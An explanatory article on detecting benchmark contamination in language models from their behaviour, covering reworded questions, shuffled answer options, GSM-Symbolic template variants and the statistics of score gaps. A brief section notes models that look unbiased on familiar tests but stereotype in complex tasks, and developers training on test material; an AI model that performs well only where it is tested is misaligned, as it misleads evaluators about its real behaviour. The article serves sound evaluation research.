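# Detecting benchmark contamination from model behaviour: rewritten tasks and new task combinations

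## What benchmark contamination is and how behaviour can reveal it

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes questions or answers from a test used to measure the model, or equivalent material. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many tests are also available. A model may then answer a test question correctly because its training data contained the answer, in which case its score overstates how well it handles questions of that kind. Inflation is the part of a benchmark score that comes from contamination and would not appear on comparable unseen questions.

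Few developers let outsiders search their training data, so researchers also look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. They mostly do this by changing the test questions and checking whether the score falls. A lower score is ambiguous, however, because the changed questions may be harder than the originals.

### How test questions reach training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. One of the best known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. Technology executives report their company's MMLU score to shareholders, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises that a computer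 marks by running the code. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly.

In machine learning, benchmark designers used to specify both the training set and the test set, which prevented test questions from leaking into the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) explains that this changed with training on web-scale data. Developers now choose their own training data and often keep it secret, while benchmark designers choose the test questions and often publish them.

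The most obvious way for a benchmark to enter training data is through publication. Designers post benchmarks on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and the crawlers that gather training text copy those pages. Zhang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks also draw on text that was already public. The reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, for example, uses Wikipedia passages. They add that anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the questions to a company that may store them and train on them later. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other routes: blog posts and solution write-ups, question-and-answer collections for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher place on a leaderboard.

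Excluding a benchmark's known sources from training data may do little to prevent contamination. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, cite a finding that excluding the websites from which MMLU's questions came reduced its contamination by only 1.5%, because copies had spread elsewhere. Restricting access to a benchmark does not fully protect it either. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), its content may still reach a model through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The material behind a private test may also be public. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a clinical-genomics benchmark that can stay secret while the published case reports behind its questions appear in ordinary web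 crawls.

GPT-4 was an early public case of suspected contamination. OpenAI reported leading results on problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, and said that there was no contamination. Yet Zhang and colleagues recount that the model solved all ten of a set of problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones might have been harder. But a separate analysis that Anwar and colleagues cite also suggests contamination. GPT-4 did better on popular problems than on obscure ones, and this advantage disappeared for problems published after its training data ended.

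### Copies, rewordings and practice

An exact copy reproduces a test item word for word. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) also lists altered copies, which may include an answer without its question, paraphrase either one, or add surrounding text such as wrong answer options. Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the answer. The paper does not count test questions that appear without any answers as contamination, though some other researchers do.

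A semantic duplicate differs more from the original. It is a training example in different words that is still enough to teach the solution to a test question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list (a list that contains other lists). The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. In the training data of Olmo 3, a model with openly published data, the researchers found a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs look quite different, but a model that has learned one has what it needs to write the other. Contamination by semantic duplicates is called soft contamination, and Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such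 duplicate for every MBPP problem.

Developers may also prepare models for the kind of task a benchmark tests, by adding question-and-answer text to early training or choosing a mix of training data that raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and distinguish it from contamination, because no test item has to leak. They compared 56 models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K for the same amount of computation. The advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned every model on the same task-relevant data.

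Memorised test items could also explain the newer models' lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant advantage on these benchmarks in their standard format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as MMLU-style multiple choice. That looks much more like skill with a format than memory of particular questions.

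However, the line between practice and contamination is blurry. Angulo and colleagues classify heavy exposure to a benchmark's question pattern as a type of contamination, even when the items themselves are new. Palavalli and colleagues continued training GPT-2 Large, a small model by later standards, on either test examples or an equal number of fresh examples of the same task. On summarisation, the two treatments mostly led to similar performance, which suggests that leaked items do not always help much more than ordinary practice.

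### Searching for copies directly

Anyone who holds the training data can search it for benchmark text. The standard method looks for shared passages of a set length, such as thirteen consecutive words (OpenAI's check for GPT-3) or fifty characters (its check for GPT-4), but it fails when the text has been reworded. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on semantic duplicates they had already confirmed, the best single filter removed 6.5% of those for Codeforces problems, and none removed even 0.3% of those for MBPP. Some developers now search more broadly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items through exact matching, near-duplicate search and an assessment of meaning.

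Outsiders can rarely repeat such a search. Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models in 2024 and found that only 9 came with open training data or adequate statistics on overlap with test sets. Disclosure in general has since declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on 100 indicators, reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 and that companies are especially opaque about training data.

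Researchers without access to the training data can still test whether a model has memorised a benchmark item. They can give the model the benchmark's name and the opening of a question, and see whether it completes the question word for word. They can also check the probability the model assigns to each word, since unfamiliar text tends to contain a few very improbable words. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, by Oren, Meister and colleagues, uses the order of the questions. If the benchmark file was not in the training data, the model should assign its published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one, so a markedly higher probability is evidence of contamination. The test has an exact guarantee on its false alarm rate and works on sets of only 1,000 examples.

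All these tests depend on exact wording, which a paraphrase or translation changes. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) both review earlier evaluations and note that the probability signal can be weak in modern models even for exact text. A developer could also train a model not to reveal its training text. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) advises against reading "no contamination detected" as proof of clean data, because the result holds only for the method and access that produced it.

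### The gap and its three parts

Researchers can compare scores without access to the training data or the model's internal probabilities. They test the same model on the original benchmark, which is the public test suspected of contamination, and on a reference benchmark. The reference may contain the same questions reworded, the same problems with new numbers, or newly written questions of the same kind. The gap is the model's score on the original minus its score on the reference, in percentage points.

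Each of those scores is a sum. It consists of the accuracy that the model would reach on such questions without contamination, plus any inflation, plus luck. Subtracting one sum from the other gives an identity:

**Gap = difference in inflation + difference in difficulty + sampling noise**

The difference in inflation is the original's inflation minus the reference's. The difference in difficulty is the number of points by which the reference is harder for this particular model for any reason other than contamination, such as clumsy rewording or a layout that the model handles badly.

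Suppose a model scores 85% on the original benchmark and 73% on the reference, and luck played no part. The 12-point gap is all inflation if the training data contained the original questions and the model would have scored 73% on both without them. But the same gap could arise with no inflation if the training data were clean and the people who wrote the reference unknowingly added an extra calculation step to many questions.

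Now suppose the training data contains the original questions and close equivalents of the reference questions. Both scores rise from 73% to 85%, so the gap is zero.

| Invented case | Score on original | Score on reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original is inflated | 73 + 12 = 85 | 73 + 0 = 73 | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| The reference is harder | 85 + 0 = 85 | 73 + 0 = 73 | 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Both are equally inflated | 73 + 12 = 85 | 73 + 12 = 85 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

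*Scores show accuracy without contamination plus inflation. Gaps show the difference in inflation plus the difference in difficulty.*

An easier reference benchmark can also hide inflation, because the difficulty term becomes negative and cancels it. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the two scores alone whether a model's score is inflated. They need separate evidence of how much harder one benchmark is than the other, for instance from the results of reference models, which are other models presumed to be mostly clean.

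### Sampling noise and wrong verdicts

Noise, at least, has a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which measures how far the score would typically stray from one draw to another, is

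√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 85% on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 78% to 92%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error drops to 1.1 points.

The noise in both scores affects the gap between them. If the two sets of questions are independent, the gap's standard error is the square root of the sum of the scores' squared standard errors. In the example, with 100 questions in each benchmark, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the interval for the 12-point gap is about 1 to 23 points. With 1,000 questions in each, the interval narrows to 8.5 to 15.5 points.

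Matching the questions can reduce the noise without requiring more of them. If every reference question is a rewrite of an original one, researchers can subtract question by question, and much of the noise cancels because a model tends to get both versions right or both wrong. Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend this pairing for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies to one model on matched pairs. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired results, the 5.7 points above shrink to 4.1. Ten variants of a single problem, however, are not ten independent questions. In real data from one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

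A false positive occurs when researchers flag a model as contaminated although its training data held nothing equivalent to the benchmark. A harder reference can cause one, and so can chance. If researchers flag every positive gap above 1.96 standard errors, they will flag about one clean model in forty even when the two benchmarks are equally hard. A false negative occurs when they judge a contaminated model to be clean. Equal inflation of both scores, an easier reference or too few questions can each cause one. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Some false negatives do little harm, because a model may have trained on the test questions without gaining anything from them, and its score is then not misleading.

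### Why safety evaluators care

Evaluators use test scores to estimate what a model can do and whether its safety training has worked. Anwar and colleagues, who set out 18 open problems in making language models safe, say contamination is one reason these estimates go wrong, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. They want detection methods that compare meaning, since most existing techniques find only verbatim copies.

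Their agenda also describes a problem that can arise even when no test questions have leaked. Developers fine-tune models to suppress bad behaviour in simple, well-known situations, but there is little evidence that the improvement extends to complicated ones. In the 2023 studies they cite, ChatGPT showed no apparent stereotyping on simple tests but strong stereotyping when researchers told it to adopt a persona or gave it a complex task. Training aimed at the familiar tests had hidden the fault, so researchers had to be more inventive to expose it.

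To address this second problem, Anwar and colleagues propose evaluations that developers have not already trained against. They suggest persona-based tests, counterfactual evaluation (a familiar task under unfamiliar rules), and procedurally generated evaluation (new test items assembled by a program). They leave open how valid these tests would remain once developers began to train for them too.

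## Rewording questions and reordering answer options

The simplest reference benchmark is a meaning-preserving rewrite of the original, which changes the wording or layout of the questions but not their meaning or answers. A model that can work out the answers should do about equally well on both versions, but one that only recognises the published text may do worse on the rewrite.

### How a rewording test works

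*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU. A language model reworded the question "When did the first Jaina temples appear?" as "At what point in time were the initial Jaina temples established?" and left the answer options alone. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, answered the original correctly and the rewrite incorrectly.

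Cohen-Inger and colleagues' method, C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector), uses a model to reword every question in a benchmark. The model is told to keep all technical terms and equations, add no information, and neither answer the question nor make it clearer. Because a rewrite that breaks these rules could change the correct answer or give it away, the researchers used one model to score how similar the original and the rewrite were and another, OpenAI's o3, to judge whether an expert would give both the same answer. These checks found faults in 1–2% of the rewrites. The researchers also went through about a fifth of the MMLU pairs by hand, concentrating on those that had done badly in the automatic checks, and had the faulty ones redone.

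The tested model then answers both versions, and the researchers compare its results item by item. Questions that it gets right twice or wrong twice do not affect the gap. What matters is b, the number it answers correctly only in the original wording, and c, the number it answers correctly only in the new wording. With n questions, the gap is 100(b − c)/n points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, shows whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

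χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

If the wording made no difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both wordings, getting 60 right only in the original wording and 40 right only in the new one. The gap is 2 points and χ² is 4, which is just significant. With 160 and 140, the gap is still 2 points but χ² is only 1.3. A model that changes its answers that often could easily produce a 2-point gap by chance.

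### Rewording when the inflation is known

Outsiders do not know how much contamination has inflated a commercial model's score, so they cannot easily check whether a rewording test measures that inflation. Zhu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *CLEAN-EVAL* by simulating contamination. They used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, to paraphrase each question and translate it into another language and back. The same model then discarded versions whose meaning had changed, and the researchers kept the remaining version least similar to the original.

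They sampled about 300 questions from each of 20 benchmarks. To simulate contamination, they put a test question into the prompt as a worked example, then asked text-davinci-003 either that question or a reworded version. For the uncontaminated score, they used a different question as the example. With all three scores, the true inflation can be compared with the gap that a rewording test would find.

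| Benchmark | Original, contaminated | Original, uncontaminated | Reworded, contaminated | Inflation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college-level questions) | 73.67 | 59.00 | 57.00 | 14.67 | 16.67 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 64.33 | 12.33 | 50.67 | 52.00 | 13.66 |
| AG News (sorting news by topic) | 53.67 | 40.67 | 53.00 | 13.00 | 0.67 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 92.00 | 90.00 | 75.00 | 2.00 | 17.00 |

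*Scores are percentages from* *CLEAN-EVAL**; inflation and gap are in points.*

On MMLU the gap was close to the true inflation. On GSM8K and AG News it was far too small, presumably because the model still connected the reworded question with the example in its prompt. On COPA it was too large. Contamination had added only 2 points, so, apart from noise, the rewording must have made the questions at least 15 points harder.

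A model has much more direct access to a question in its prompt than to one from its training data, so Zhu and colleagues also trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on test questions for about 40 passes. The results were again mixed. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the contaminated model scored 99.67% on the originals and 73.67% on the rewrites, close to the uncontaminated model's 72%. On RTE, a similar test, its score on the rewrites was almost 13 points below the uncontaminated model's.

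These experiments also show that checking whether rewrites keep the original meaning can greatly affect scores. On SST2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, text-davinci-003 scored 78% on the checked rewrites and 56% when the researchers skipped the check. Bad rewrites can evidently produce a gap of more than 20 points without contamination.

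### Results for real models

Cohen-Inger and colleagues applied C-BOD to 32 models as their developers had released them. The table gives the MMLU scores of the five OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote the questions.

| Model | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Gap (points) | Loss relative to original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.96 | 72.37 | 2.59 | 3.46% |
| GPT-4o | 83.88 | 81.46 | 2.42 | 2.88% |
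| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.68 | 67.53 | 2.15 | 3.09% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.63 | 84.30 | 2.33 | 2.68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.56 | 88.35 | 2.21 | 2.44% |

All five gaps are statistically significant, but the number of points lost shows hardly any trend from older to newer models. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, lost about as many points as the older models, even though they are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Cohen-Inger and colleagues conclude that newer models cope better with rewording, but they divide each loss by the original score, which makes the same loss look smaller when the score is higher.

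Of the other 27 models, which were smaller and open, 22 did significantly worse on Claude's rewrites and 20 did significantly worse on a second set written by a DeepSeek model. Reasoning training made no consistent difference here either. The reasoning version of Microsoft's 14.7-billion-parameter Phi lost 303 correct answers on Claude's rewrites and 142 on DeepSeek's, while the ordinary version lost 294 and 246. The figures for open models need some caution because the accuracies and the counts do not always match. For Gemma-4B, the accuracies imply a loss of 12 points on Claude's rewrites, but the count implies a loss of less than 2 points.

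C-BOD sets how strongly to reword through the rewriting model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. On MMLU the researchers used 0.5 with Claude and 1.0 with DeepSeek, so the temperature and the rewriting model changed together. Despite the higher temperature, DeepSeek's rewrites were closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.83, and the average loss was slightly smaller. The MMLU results therefore cannot show whether stronger rewording uncovers more contamination.

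Models with higher scores tended to lose more points on the reworded questions, which Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret as greater dependence on the published wording. Faulty rewrites would have the same effect. Suppose 3% of the rewrites had become unanswerable. Every model would have to guess on those questions, and with four options it would get about a quarter of them right. A model that normally scores 90% would lose about 2 points overall (0.03 × 65), while one that normally scores 28% would lose only 0.1, because it already does little better than guessing. The smallest Llama model in the test scored 28%, and its score did not change significantly.

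Some of the paper's examples look faulty. One MMLU question asks which option is not a characteristic of bacteria, and the rewrite asks which option "fails to represent a defining trait". Bacteria have characteristics that do not define them, so the rewrite may have more than one right answer. Another rewrite drops the word "reciprocal" from an algebra problem, which turns 7 ÷ (1/y) = 4 into 7 ÷ y = 4. As printed, neither version has the whole-number solution that the problem calls for. The paper presents Qwen3-14B's errors on both rewrites as possible signs of overfitting.

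### A near-null result on olympiad problems

Rewording does not always lower scores. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 121 problems from mathematics competitions. Each requires the model to construct an object, such as a matrix with certain properties, that a program can check. Training data often includes olympiad problems, so the researchers had GPT-4o reword the problem statements and compared 12 models' scores on the two versions, following an earlier method called ConStat. They left out o1 and o3-mini.

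Scores on the two versions were almost the same. The exception was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points higher on the original wording (the range is two standard errors). That difference is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers ran the test on 12 models. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 12 uncontaminated models is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

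The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to about 0.4%. With a standard error of 1.8 points, chance alone would produce a deviation of at least 4.0 points about 2.6% of the time (the p-value), so the result is not significant at the stricter threshold. Balunović and colleagues concluded that contamination was minimal, and added that even a real effect of this size would not have changed o1-mini's rank.

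However, the test had little chance of finding inflated scores in seven of the 12 models, which solved fewer than 8% of the problems. GPT-4o, for example, solved only 3.9%, so its score could not have been inflated by 5 points. The test was informative only for the other five models, which scored between 13% and 29%. Four of those were reasoning models: o1-mini, QwQ, Gemini Flash Thinking and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had also altered many of the competition problems when they built the benchmark, for instance by replacing fixed numbers with adjustable ones. A model that had memorised a competition solution could have used it equally well on both versions. By September 2025 GPT-5 was solving 82% of the problems, so a repeat with newer models would have a much better chance of detecting a gap.

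### Memory or sensitivity to wording

Language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt even when they have never seen the question. This could explain a gap between scores on original and reworded questions without any contamination, particularly if the rewriting model phrases things awkwardly or loses a detail. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) warn in *When Benchmarks Leak* that rewriting may change a question's meaning or difficulty. They also contaminated a Mistral model on purpose, and it did almost as well on reworded questions as on the leaked ones, so rewording can miss contamination altogether.

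A model that rewrites benchmark questions may simplify them, and an easier reference benchmark hides inflated scores on the original. It may also write in a style that gives itself and closely related models an advantage. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) describes a similar problem with a quiz in which a model has to pick out the original question from among altered versions. The altered versions are often less fluent, so a model may choose the original because it sounds more natural, without having memorised it.

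Using two models to rewrite the questions helps rule out one model's quirks as the cause of a drop in scores. In the C-BOD results, the open model Starling-7B scored 59.4% on the original MMLU questions, 58.2% on Claude's rewrites and 58.1% on DeepSeek's. Yi-6B, also open, scored 63.2% on the originals and about 60.6% on both sets of rewrites. Something about the original wording helped these models. That wording may have been in their training data, or the original questions may have been clearer than either set of rewrites.

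Cohen-Inger and colleagues also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions they considered less likely to be contaminated, and report similar trends. This result is at least as consistent with sensitivity to wording as with memorisation.

A better control is to reword questions that the model cannot have seen, using the same rewriting model and the same instructions. The gap on these questions shows how much the rewording costs by itself, and researchers can subtract it:

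**Gap left to explain = gap on public questions − gap on unseen questions**

If rewording lowers a model's score by 3 points on a public benchmark and by 2 points on unseen questions of the same kind, only the remaining 1 point can be attributed to contamination. Both drops are noisy, so measuring the difference between them takes many questions.

### Confidence on questions known to be unseen

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, did run this control, though they measured confidence instead of accuracy. They reasoned that a contaminated model may still answer a reworded question correctly but be less sure of its answer. In their method, the model first answers a question. The researchers then ask it whether that answer is correct and record the probability it assigns to "Yes". They repeat this with the reworded question and subtract the second probability from the first. If d̄ is the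 average difference over n questions and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is

t = d̄/(s/√n)

A large positive t means that the model is more confident on the original wording than chance would explain.

The researchers took unseen questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security released after the models they were studying. They trained Llama 2 and a Mistral model on the answers to 1,000 of its biology questions and held out another 400. Both models were significantly more confident in the original wording of the questions used in training (p = 0.00000006 for Llama and 0.0002 for Mistral), but not of the 400 held-out questions (p = 0.92 and 0.75). Copies of the two models without the extra training showed no significant difference on either set.

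Rewording alone therefore did not cause a false alarm, even though two human annotators found that about one rewrite in ten had either changed the meaning or left the question as it was. Llama 2 had reworded the questions it was tested on, so the researchers had Mistral reword them instead, in case the rewriting model's style mattered, and got the same verdicts. This is good evidence for the confidence test, at least on these two models and this kind of question, but it does not show that accuracy would have held up equally well.

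Zhang, Lin and Wan then tested ten open models, whose names they withheld in the results, on six public benchmarks. Of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, 24 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about three. Seven would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests. Some of these models had therefore probably seen some of these benchmarks, but a difference in confidence cannot be converted into the number of points by which contamination inflated a score.

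### Shuffling the answer options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question avoids the problem of faulty rewriting, because every word stays the same. In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) take questions with four options, which can appear in 24 different orders. They calculate the probability that a model assigns to the question and options together in each order, and flag the question as leaked if the published order has the highest probability. As in Oren and colleagues' test of question order, the reasoning is that without contamination the published order should come out on top only by chance, here about once in 24 times. The method requires access to the model's probabilities and does not directly measure its accuracy.

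The method was tested on 1,000 MMLU questions, with Llama 2 trained on half of them. After one pass through that half, the method correctly classified 71% of the 1,000 questions as leaked or not, and after ten passes 91%. With Qwen2 and CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark, it classified 60% correctly after one pass and 97% after five.

The method also flagged many MMLU questions that were not in the added training data. The precision and recall that Ni and colleagues report imply a false alarm rate of about 20% after one pass, compared with about 6% on the Chinese benchmark. Llama 2 may have seen some of these questions in its earlier training. Answer options also often have a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, which a model may prefer even if it hasn't seen the question.

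A developer or benchmark designer may already have shuffled the options before training, so Ni and colleagues have a second version of the method that flags a question if *any* order has an unusually high probability. This version is much weaker than the first. It did no better than chance after a single pass, though it was right 80–85% of the time after ten.

The researchers then examined 35 open models. The strongest result was for Qwen2-72B on a Chinese medical benchmark, where the model preferred the published order for 42% of the questions. Those questions have five options and therefore 120 possible orders, so chance would account for less than 1%. On CMMLU, the models preferred the published order about 4% of the time, as chance predicts. The second version of the method flagged many more CMMLU questions, especially for Qwen models, and Ni and colleagues suspect that someone had shuffled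 the options before the models were trained on them.

Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, tested option shuffling independently. For each of four models, they picked 600 questions that the model had answered wrongly and that did not appear to be in its training data, then trained it on half of them for ten passes. They scored the method by F1, which is high only if most flagged questions had leaked and most leaked questions were flagged. The method's F1 was 79–85% on MMLU and 78–96% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. A version that compares the options two at a time did about as well, and for a question with ten options it needs 90 calculations instead of 3.6 million.

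In the same experiments, a method that checks whether the model can reproduce the text of the options performed best overall. But it gave false alarms on questions with generic options such as "True" and "False", which a model can easily produce without having seen the question.

A leaked question does not always raise the score, either. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 51% of the MMLU questions that this text-reproduction method had flagged for it. Hidayat and colleagues also made a cleaned version of MMLU by removing every question that at least one model had both been flagged for and answered correctly. This removed 47% of the benchmark, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Accuracy fell, but the drop does not cleanly measure inflation, because removing questions that models got right lowers their scores whether or not they had memorised the answers.

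## Changing names, numbers and conditions in a problem

A reworded question has the same answer as the original, so a model that recognises it can still give the memorised answer. If researchers also change the numbers, the memorised answer is usually wrong and the model has to work out a new one. A template variant puts new names or numbers into the fixed structure of an original question.

### Turning a question into a template

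*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) contains the best-known template variants, which are based on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. In one of these problems, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The solver has to find the number of balls in the tube, which is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

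To make a template, the researchers mark every name and number that can change and give each a set of allowed values. They then add conditions that keep the question valid. In this problem, the numbers of the four kinds of toy must add up to the total. A question about sharing sweets might need numbers that divide evenly. A program then draws values that meet the conditions and calculates the answer.

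| Quantity | Original value | Range in the template | An invented variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 25 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100–500 | 200 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 105 |

A model that has only memorised "14" will get this variant wrong, but one that has memorised the steps (add the first three numbers, then subtract from the total) will get it right. Template variants can therefore expose memorised answers but not memorised methods, which raise the score on both versions. Newly written questions, such as those in GSM1k, also change the problem's structure.

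Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that no original values remained in each template, and that the original values met the template's conditions and gave the original answer. They also read ten random variants of each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

However, Desi Ivanova and two co-authors point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that the published ranges for this example exclude the original total and answer. The original needs only two-digit arithmetic, while every variant has a three-digit total, so the variants may be harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

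### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 variants of each, making 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. They reported that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original 100 questions than the centre of their variant scores, and suggested contamination as one explanation.

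| Model | Original (%) | Variants, average (%) | Standard deviation across the 50 sets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

When the researchers changed only the names, models scored close to their original results. Changing only the numbers lowered scores more and made them vary more from set to set, and changing both lowered scores further. A model that remembers answers would show this pattern, since "14" is still correct after a change of name. But a clean model that makes more mistakes with larger numbers would show it too.

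Some of the published scores look like copying errors. Five base models have the same mean score and standard deviation on the variants as their fine-tuned versions. Gemma-7b scored 50% on the original questions and its fine-tuned version scored 33%, yet both are listed at 25.6 ± 3.25% on the variants. The base model's 24-point gap, the largest in the study, is therefore doubtful.

### How much is chance?

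Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the variation between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini about 15 points higher. Ivanova and colleagues replied that variation of this size is expected. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly has a standard error of 4 points on a set of 100.

If the 50 sets were independent, the best and worst scores would typically be about 4.5 standard errors, or 18 points, apart. The observed spreads are smaller, probably because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates. If a model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others, its total score varies less between sets. The spread is therefore not evidence of contamination or unusually fragile reasoning.

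Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's scores on the original and the variants with Fisher's exact test, which shows whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain. Only four of the 25 differences were significant at the 5% level. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and a Mistral model did worse on the variants, while Llama3-8b did better. The results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b rest on the doubtful scores.

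They also tested whether models did worse on the variants in general. They picked one model from each of seven families, because related models are likely to behave alike. The decline was just significant when they used the largest model in each family (p = 0.047), but not when they used the smallest (p = 0.078).

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a grade-school problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so chance should play almost no part. Gemma2-9b failed some renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly. Their argument is a reasonable one about whether models reason reliably, but it does not help establish contamination, because an uncontaminated model can be unreliable too.

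The two sides also used statistical tests that err in opposite directions. Fisher's test treats the original and variant questions as unrelated, although they share templates, so it can miss real differences. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average of the 50 variant scores with the original score as if the original score were exact, which makes small gaps look more certain than they are.

A simple compromise is to treat the original questions as a 51st set and ask how unusual their score is. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above its variant average, and a set would score at least that far from the average about 9% of the time by chance. Phi-2's is 3.3 standard deviations above, which would happen well under 1% of the time. So a few of the gaps are too large to be luck, but most could be due to chance.

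### Larger numbers

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that takes the shared templates into account. They also measured how large the numbers in each question were, by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the toy problem, γ is 5.1 for the numbers in the original question (31, 8, 9 and 62) and 6.8 for those in the invented variant (40, 25, 30 and 200). Across the benchmark, the numbers were significantly larger in the variants than in the originals.

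The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each language model's results. If p is the probability of a correct answer,

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bV + cγ + u

Here V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original question, and u adjusts separately for how hard each template is. A negative b means the language model does worse on variants than on originals with numbers of the same size.

Without the γ term, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant difference between originals and variants, before any correction for running 20 tests. Chance alone would produce about one. Gemma-7b, with its doubtful 24-point gap, was not among the eight. With the γ term included, four of the eight differences were no longer significant. This weakens the evidence for contamination, but it does not prove that larger numbers caused those four gaps, because an extra term also makes the estimate of b less certain.

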